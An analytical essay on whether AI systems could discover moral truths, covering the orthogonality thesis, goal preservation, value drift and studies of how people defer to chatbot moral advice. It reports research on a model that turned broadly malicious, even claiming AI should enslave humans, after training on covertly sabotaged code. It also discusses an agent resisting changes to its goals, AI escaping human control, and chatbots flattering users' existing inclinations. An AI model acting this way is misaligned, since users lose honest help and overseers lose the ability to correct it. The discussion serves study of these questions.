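A reader tested the argument on a well-known imaginary stamp-collecting machine. Nick Hay described an early version, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. It exchanges data with the internet for a year and uses a model of the universe to simulate the effects of whatever it sends. In the reader's version, the model is magically accurate. The machine calculates how many stamps each possible sequence of messages would produce, then sends the sequence that produces the most. Its model would contain everything there is to know about suffering, but the machine would use that knowledge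 only to get more stamps.

Campolo replied that the reader had left out the word "conscious". His claim covers only conscious agents, and he doubts that the stamp collector can think anything important, since it produces stamps whatever it thinks. If it were a conscious agent in his sense, he believes it would eventually ask why it was collecting stamps and whether anything was worth doing, and would end up acting morally.

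Consciousness may not make the difference here. If we made the stamp collector suffer every time it sent a message but left the rule that chooses its messages unchanged, it would still send whatever produced the most stamps. It lacks a connection between its thoughts about what to do and its actions. Campolo has since made this condition explicit in *From nothing to important actions*, a post of April 2026, which requires that an agent's reasoning can affect what it does without being restricted to any particular goal. He had already allowed in 2025 that some unconscious machines might share whatever properties make conscious agents become moral, though he couldn't say what those properties were.

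This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. If a conscious machine went on collecting stamps for a thousand years, a defender could always say that the machine didn't know enough yet or that something was blocking its reasoning. But Campolo says it would be evidence against his claim if people built many different kinds of AI and none ever acted morally without moral instructions. He thinks it is too early to draw that conclusion, because nobody has made much progress towards machines of the right kind.

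A later post describes how reasoning might gradually take control. Campolo borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a "wanton", a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it, as Frankfurt thought was true of animals and very young children. Several forces push Campolo's wanton towards each available action, and it takes the action with the largest total. Here is an invented example, in which a household robot finds a mouse trapped behind the fridge:

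| Force | Keep vacuuming | Free the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 5 | 0 |
| Reward for finishing on time | 2 | 0 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The robot keeps vacuuming. If its habit weakened from 5 to 3, it would free the mouse. Campolo argues that a robot able to reason about itself would notice these forces, ask which of them it should follow, and come to prefer being moved by what seems worth doing after reliable reasoning. It would then no longer be a wanton. But Campolo assumes that such agents will agree that reducing suffering is worth doing. If the robot's reasoning instead gave the 6 to a spotless floor, the same process would make it more committed to cleaning.

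### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Many people accept the thesis because the stamp collector's planning machinery would work equally well if it counted coins or lives saved.

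According to the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine could have terrible goals. This rules out the argument that a machine will be good because it is intelligent, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one with terrible goals. Bostrom wrote that the thesis could be true even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent could be brilliant at planning without understanding those facts. The thesis is therefore compatible with Campolo's claim that some kinds of agent become moral as they learn. A stronger version, on which no goal makes an agent harder to build except to the extent that the goal is hard to pursue, would threaten Campolo's claim more, but it needs a separate argument.

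Campolo thinks an agent's design limits what it will value. He imagines a robot that has a very humanlike brain, feels pleasure, pain and empathy, and has been to school. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants. An engineer could add a device that made the robot walk towards every elephant it saw, but the device would work by overriding most of the robot's thinking. The example gives good reason to doubt that values are arbitrary in robots this similar to us, but no reason to expect other machines to share our values.

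*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* argues that people who fear AI will destroy humanity use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis is about skill at reaching goals. If general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals, the thesis may not apply to the machines they fear. This is a real gap in the argument, but a machine might need only the narrower skill to escape control, and being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up.

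The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He says most writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. An AI that collects stamps would collect fewer if it came to prefer coins, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Totschnig thinks this view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. Campolo reads him as claiming that a general intelligence can't separate its goals from its understanding of the world. Totschnig's abstract makes the weaker claim that a general AI "may very well come to modify its final goal" as its understanding develops.

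The weaker claim, that a machine's goal can change, is easy to defend. Even a perfectly rational stamp collector would agree to start preferring coins next year if someone reliably promised it a billion stamps for doing so. Real machines are also unlikely to be perfectly rational. But a goal can change for the worse, and Totschnig has elsewhere considered that a superintelligence might end up with values quite different from ours.

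### Starting slightly wrong

Human moral reasoning starts from instincts about food, sex, friendship and physical safety, which are complicated and hard to write into a machine. Another reader of Campolo's work worried that if engineers got some of these instincts slightly wrong, the machine might reason flawlessly from the mistake to a morality that humans would never accept.

Campolo replied that nobody has done the experiments that would show how likely this is. He thinks the objection exaggerates how much morality depends on evolved instincts, and again cites people's concern for snakes and insects. He accepts that starting points matter, and that an agent first rewarded for selfish acts might need more time, more experience or outside help to become moral.

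How much a small mistake matters depends on whether reasoning corrects it or magnifies it. Suppose a machine's values start one unit away from ours, and each round of reflection multiplies the distance by k:

distance after n rounds = kⁿ

If each round of reflection multiplies a starting distance of 1 by k, the distance after 20 rounds is about 0.01 when k is 0.8 and about 38 when k is 1.2. Human reflection seems to have both effects. Comparing a snake with a dog can correct a prejudice, while applying a seemingly harmless principle without exceptions can lead people far from ordinary decency. Neither Campolo nor his critic has shown which effect would usually be stronger in a machine.

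Campolo adds in a later post that any real machine will absorb human biases from its designers and training data, which will make it more likely to conclude that suffering is bad. That makes an alien morality less likely. But the more the machine's conclusions depend on those biases, the less reason we have to say it reached them independently.

### People and language models compared

Language models are the best available machines to compare with people, although nobody designed them to follow the human route.

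| Step | In people | In language models | Is it present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Pain, pleasure, disgust and care for others | Preferences left by training, which may or may not involve feeling | Disputed |
| A model of other minds | Children learn it from other people and from their own feelings | Learned mainly from text | Largely present for written cases |
| A workspace | Working memory | The text of the conversation, written reasoning and internal activity | Present in some form |
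| Abstraction | People class dogs and snakes together as animals that can suffer | The same categories, mostly taken from human writing | Present |
| Noticing inconsistency | People often see it when two cases are side by side | The best models have fairly consistent values, with substantial gaps | Partly present |
| Lasting change | One experience can change a habit | A conversation ordinarily leaves the network as it was | Mostly absent |
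| Social correction | Friends, opponents and the people one has harmed | Raters, developers and users | Present, but different |

Models do fairly well on written tests of understanding other minds. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, though it had trouble recognising when someone had made an embarrassing remark by accident. But a model could predict what hurts people without caring about them, just as a torturer can understand his victim.

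The workspace may be the part of the human route that language models match most closely. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like structure in these models. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and they learn to do it well because developers reward correct answers. Campolo thinks people learn to use working memory in much the same way, because it gets good results. A model can then apply the same habits to ethics. But its reasoning ends in an answer, whereas Campolo's free agent can reason its way to a new set of values.

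The biggest difference is that reaching a new moral view can have a lasting effect on a person but not, by itself, on a model. Nora would find the next snake easier to free, but a model could reach the same conclusion about snakes in a thousand conversations and have to work it out again in the next one. Developers can save the conclusion in a file of notes for the model to consult, but a note telling it to free snakes may work more like an instruction than a value. To change the network itself, someone has to choose to train it on what it concluded.

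When people train a model by scoring its answers, their judgment affects which moral conclusions it keeps. If raters in 1500 had scored a model's answers, they would have marked down replies that condemned the witch hunts, and the next version would have condemned them less often. People also punish humans who challenge them, as the Philadelphia Quakers punished Benjamin Lay, but the Quakers couldn't directly change what he believed.

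### Values that nobody chose

Training can give a model values that its developers never specified. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended.

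The method forces a model to choose even if it has no real preference, so some of the scale may come from the wording of the questions. If the preferences are genuine, they would be an evaluation in Campolo's sense, since they rank states of the world, but not a revised one. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4o thought about nationality and decided that some lives mattered more. People who discover a bias like this in themselves are usually embarrassed and try to correct it. A more relevant test would be to show the model its own ranking and see whether it changed its later choices, including choices about groups that nobody had mentioned.

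In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues produced a much broader change by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model's answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave answers like these about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

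In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. This model did not become broadly malicious. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the exchange implied about the assistant, because sabotaging a trusting user suggests a bad character in a way that helping a teacher doesn't.

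This resembles one part of the human route. The training extended a narrow lesson to cases that shared an abstract moral feature, much as learning about hurt people and dogs might make someone care about a hurt snake. But training did this by adjusting the network to make the flawed code more probable, and making the model malicious in general was apparently an easy way to do that. The model didn't compare two cases and decide that sabotage was acceptable. A person who turned cruel after a month of writing bad code would seem to have been corrupted, not to have reasoned her way to a new moral view.

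In *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, another post from April 2026, Campolo reports asking several models to reason impartially from evidence about whether anything matters. They tended to answer that suffering, wellbeing and consciousness do. He doubts that training models to be harmless explains these answers, because one of the models was a version of Mistral that would also explain how to build a bomb. He suggests using a model's conclusion to guide what it says afterwards, which would be a simple way of revising evaluations through reasoning.

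Campolo calls these findings preliminary, and they come from only 20 to 30 exchanges. When he simply asked "Does anything matter?", the models tended to give nihilistic or existentialist answers. Since their views changed with the length of the question, those views were not yet beliefs. The models may also have been averaging what moral philosophers have written, which Campolo finds more convincing than most of the other explanations but not solid. He proposes training a model from scratch on different data, which would be a much better test.

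### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company also uses it in training. Unlike most attempts to give a machine values, it allows for the possibility that the machine will improve on them. Anthropic admits that its own understanding of ethics is limited and doesn't want to hold Claude to the company's mistakes. Where Claude sees "further and more truly" than people do, Anthropic hopes it will help them see better.

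The constitution restricts what Claude may do with such a view. Claude should try to persuade people through legitimate argument and keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour. If it reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, it should take that as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment, although Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

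A machine with these instructions in 1500 could have refused to draft a death warrant and told the court why, but it could not have forged a pardon. It might not have reached the right view, however, because its makers would have written the list of shared values. If they had included the duty to punish witches, the machine would have had to treat its doubts about the burnings as evidence that it had made a mistake.

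## How could people tell a machine's moral discovery from its mistake?

If a machine had concluded in 1500 that nobody should burn witches, most people who read its argument would have thought the machine was broken. Mathematicians have a better way to judge a machine's surprising claims. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Even someone who distrusts the model or can't follow its argument can run the check. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

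People could also write moral arguments in Lean, which would check whether the conclusions follow from the premises. It would accept the argument that a court must not kill a certain woman because courts must not kill the innocent and she is innocent. It would also accept the argument that the court must burn her because courts must burn witches and she is a witch. Checking the steps settles most of what mathematicians want to know because they mostly agree about their axioms, but people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the premises.

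David Enoch has suggested that AI could generate moral hypotheses for people to assess. Chemists already work like this. They don't mind whether the idea for a molecule came from a theory or a dream, as long as they can test it. The machine wouldn't need to be a moral agent or believe what it wrote. But people would have to recognise a good claim even if it condemned something they enjoyed, and not let a clever argument persuade them of a bad one.

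Assessors would also have to be very accurate. Suppose one claim in a thousand is a real discovery, and assessors accept 90 per cent of the discoveries and 5 per cent of everything else. Out of 1,000 claims, they would accept about one discovery and 50 mistakes, so fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted claims would be discoveries.

### Does moral reasoning track the truth?

In 2021 a reader told Campolo that moral theories were catastrophic, vague or dependent on intuitions, and gave classical utilitarianism as an example of a catastrophic one. A machine that controlled the world and tried to maximise total happiness might replace humans with creatures that were easier to please. The reader then asked why anyone should expect philosophical reasoning to lead to moral truth, and how engineers could make sure that a machine's reasoning did. If the aim is to find out what humans value rather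 than what is true, the reader added, the problem is again how to give machines human values.

It is awkward to object both that a utilitarian machine would be catastrophic and that other moral theories rely on intuitions. People call the machine catastrophic because what it would do horrifies them, and this horror is itself a moral intuition. If intuitions are good enough to refute one theory, relying on them can't be a decisive objection to the others.

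Campolo replied with an account of truth based on tasks. Believing that Tokyo is in China won't hurt someone travelling from Paris to Berlin, but it could ruin a trip around the world. A machine with many different tasks therefore needs beliefs that work for all of them. Campolo expects it to learn about electromagnetism, because light is almost everywhere. He also expects it to learn that some brain states are pleasant experiences and that rocks have no such experiences. If it also had some control over its goals, he thinks there is a real chance it would decide these experiences were valuable.

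Campolo's test works for the belief that burns hurt, because a robot nurse without that belief would soon injure a patient. But if an engineer deleted only the nurse's belief that pain is bad, and left everything it knew about what patients avoid and complain about, the nurse would predict their behaviour as well as before. It might stop looking after them, but that is a failure only if looking after them is its task. Campolo's account explains how a machine could learn the facts about suffering, but not how anyone could check the step from those facts to a value.

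*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes the idea that, if moral realism is true, AI could be a "moral microscope" that detects facts about right and wrong. It also reports Klincewicz and Frank's objection that, without a reliable way of knowing moral facts, such an AI may mistake bias for fact. People could test early microscopes on things they could already see, such as the legs of a flea, before trusting them with smaller things. They would have to test a moral microscope in a similar way against human moral judgment, but that judgment is what they want it to correct.

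### A claim about dogs

Suppose a model generates the claim that it is wrong to breed dogs to be as attached to people as they are. Its argument is that nobody should create a need in another creature without intending to meet it, and that people have bred dogs to crave company but leave them alone all day. There are at least five ways to check whether the claim is right, which is a separate question from whether anyone has made it before.

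One way to tell them apart is to compare the machine's claim with judgments people already hold after careful thought, as in reflective equilibrium. Most people would condemn a man who got his wife addicted to a drug so that she would always be glad to see him, but they think enjoying a dog's welcome is harmless. If the two cases are alike, one of these judgments has to change, but careful people could disagree about which. This check is also biased against the most important discoveries, because people are least willing to give up the judgments they are surest of. A judge in 1500 might have rejected the case against witch hunts for that reason.

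Another way to check is to ask other models. Suppose a model endorses 70 per cent of true moral claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and that the claim about dogs initially seems as likely to be true as false. If five models endorsed it independently, the odds that it was true would rise to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five had learned the same opinion from the same books, their agreement would count as only one endorsement, and the odds would be only 7 to 3.

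Models from different companies share biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas and said "no" more often than "yes". The bias towards "no" would push such models to condemn breeding these dogs if they were asked whether it was acceptable, but to defend it if they were asked whether it was wrong. The models might agree with one another in both cases.

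A third check is the quality of the argument. The argument about dogs is quite good, but the same model could probably write a good reply, such as that a dog bred to be aloof would be a different dog, so the affectionate one has not been made worse off. People tend to like the moral explanations that models write, so an argument that seems convincing is weak evidence of a discovery. Close reading can still identify bad arguments, such as those that contradict themselves or would also forbid people to have children.

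Checking the facts is more dependable. Researchers can study whether dogs suffer when left alone, how many hours it takes, and whether breeding is the cause. If most dogs sleep happily until their owners come home, the argument fails, although the claim might still be right for some other reason. Checking the facts would have helped in the witch trials, where the courts relied on worthless confessions. But the facts alone would not settle whether it is wrong to create a need one doesn't intend to meet.

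Finally, people could wait and see whether later generations agree, though the models themselves might cause that agreement. If nearly everyone thinks by 2076 that breeding such dogs was wrong, they might have learned something about dogs, or they might have been influenced by 50 years of using models whose output repeated the claim.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, showed how easily chatbots can change people's moral judgements. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each one with a chatbot that favoured either moral rules or the best overall consequences. Each chatbot moved people towards its own approach. Two weeks after that, a randomly chosen person who had talked to the consequentialist chatbot would have a stronger consequentialist leaning than a randomly chosen person from the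 other group about 70 per cent of the time.

The participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. But the two chatbots shifted similar people's judgments in different directions, so people coming to agree with a chatbot is poor evidence that it is right. Agreement about the dogs would be stronger evidence if people had heard the best arguments on both sides, and if those who agreed included breeders, who have the most to lose.

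People don't have to be certain before they act on such a claim. Leaving dogs alone for fewer hours would do little harm if the model were wrong, while allowing a breed to die out would be much harder to reverse.

### Taking a moral view on trust

A dog owner could also skip the checks and trust the model's claim. People trust doctors this way all the time, but many philosophers think that moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else says it is true, is worse. Gudmunsen discusses an example from Alison Hills in which Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong and believes her without thinking it through. If the friend had told her that a mushroom was poisonous, her trust would seem normal.

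Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She doesn't know why eating meat is wrong, so she may not realise that the same reasons apply to chicken. Sarah McGrath's explanation is that it is very hard to identify people with better moral judgment than one's own. Eleanor can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but she can check her friend's moral verdicts only against her own moral views. If she trusts whoever agrees with her most often, she will choose the adviser least likely to teach her anything. Andreas Mogensen thinks deference is inauthentic, because people's moral beliefs should express who they are.

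In a 2014 paper, Enoch defended moral deference by arguing that if someone else is more likely to be right about how to treat people, insisting on my own judgment puts those people at greater risk of being wronged. This is a strong reply to Hills and Mogensen, since an animal gains nothing from Eleanor's understanding or authenticity. But it works only if she can tell who is more reliable, which McGrath doubts.

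Being good at mathematics would not show that a machine is reliable about ethics. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* acknowledges that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but attributes this largely to developers' deliberate efforts to make them safe. A model could be equally capable without those efforts.

An explanation can remove much of the difficulty. If Eleanor's friend describes how farms treat animals, and Eleanor sees for herself why that matters, she is no longer relying on her friend's word. Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that good reasons can rationally change our minds even when they come from someone we don't trust. But Eleanor has to be able to follow the explanation. If it were 400 pages long and she read only the summary, she would be deferring again.

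### Do people weigh the reasons?

Landes and colleagues tested whether people weigh the reasons an AI gives them or defer to it. In their first experiment, 189 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an uncle a laptop for the agreed $200 after learning it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o had written arguments for the selfish and the unselfish choice in each dilemma. People who read the selfish arguments gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than a philosopher made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy overall.

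In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma and then talked to a chatbot. For about half of them, the researchers had made the chatbot give useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated its advice far below the normal chatbot's. But when the two chatbots then gave the same sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, they were about equally persuasive. People's answers changed by 18.5 points on average, though some of that change may only reflect how much people's answers vary when they answer the same question twice.

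These results suggest that people respond more to the advice than to its source, but the third experiment makes it doubtful that they were weighing the reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd ones may have put people off. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants.

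Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice lets people escape a dilemma with little effort. But people who receive a recommendation without reasons may also think of the reasons themselves, which is easy when the question is whether to keep a promise to an uncle. It would be harder with an unfamiliar claim like the one about dogs, so people would need the model's reasons more.

People may also not notice that a chatbot has influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes a 2023 study in which 80 per cent of participants said ChatGPT's statements had not affected their answers, although their answers tended to agree with whichever statement they had read. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after a model argued against it. The paper contrasts this with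 earlier evidence that people typically give others' advice a weight of only 20 to 30 per cent, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of participants and the second is how far a person moves towards the advice. The study also didn't test counterarguments from humans.

Advice that people like doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the model much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant. People gave £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person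 and £30.40 without advice.

The model's replies supported what the person was already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was only £36.70. This is a problem for Enoch's proposal, because people can't assess a moral hypothesis if the model drops it as soon as they say what they want. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that moral assistants that rely on the user's own principles risk becoming echo chambers, while those that decide for the user could weaken people's ability to think about morality.

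### A view from outside the species

Gudmunsen hopes that machines could challenge human moral views instead of repeating them. People correct individual biases by comparing their views with other people's, but this doesn't work for biases that all humans share. Gudmunsen says that consulting more humans about those is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Intelligent aliens would be more useful, but in their absence, machines with values of their own might help people see which of their moral views are peculiar to humans.

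Gudmunsen supports this with research on groups whose members think differently. In a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, varied groups of fairly good problem-solvers often did better than groups of the best individuals. The evidence from real teams is mixed, perhaps because varied groups have more conflict. Unlike moral problems, the problems in the model have a score for every solution, so the group can tell when somebody has improved on the last one. A machine with an unusual point of view might suggest better moral ideas, but people would still have to work out which ones were better.

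Present language models are also much less alien than Gudmunsen's argument requires. They don't get hungry or fear snakes, but they learned from the writing of people who do. Maier and colleagues note that models can even amplify human biases. A model may detect a pattern that no human reader has noticed, because it has processed much more text, but that is different from having an independent view of what matters.

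The evolved agents that Gudmunsen favours might be more independent. If one that had never encountered human writing concluded that suffering was bad whoever experienced it, that would be much better evidence than agreement among five chatbots. It would not be conclusive, because evolution might have given the agent some of the same biases it gave us. If the agent concluded that suffering didn't matter, the reason might be that it had escaped a human prejudice or that it had never felt pain.
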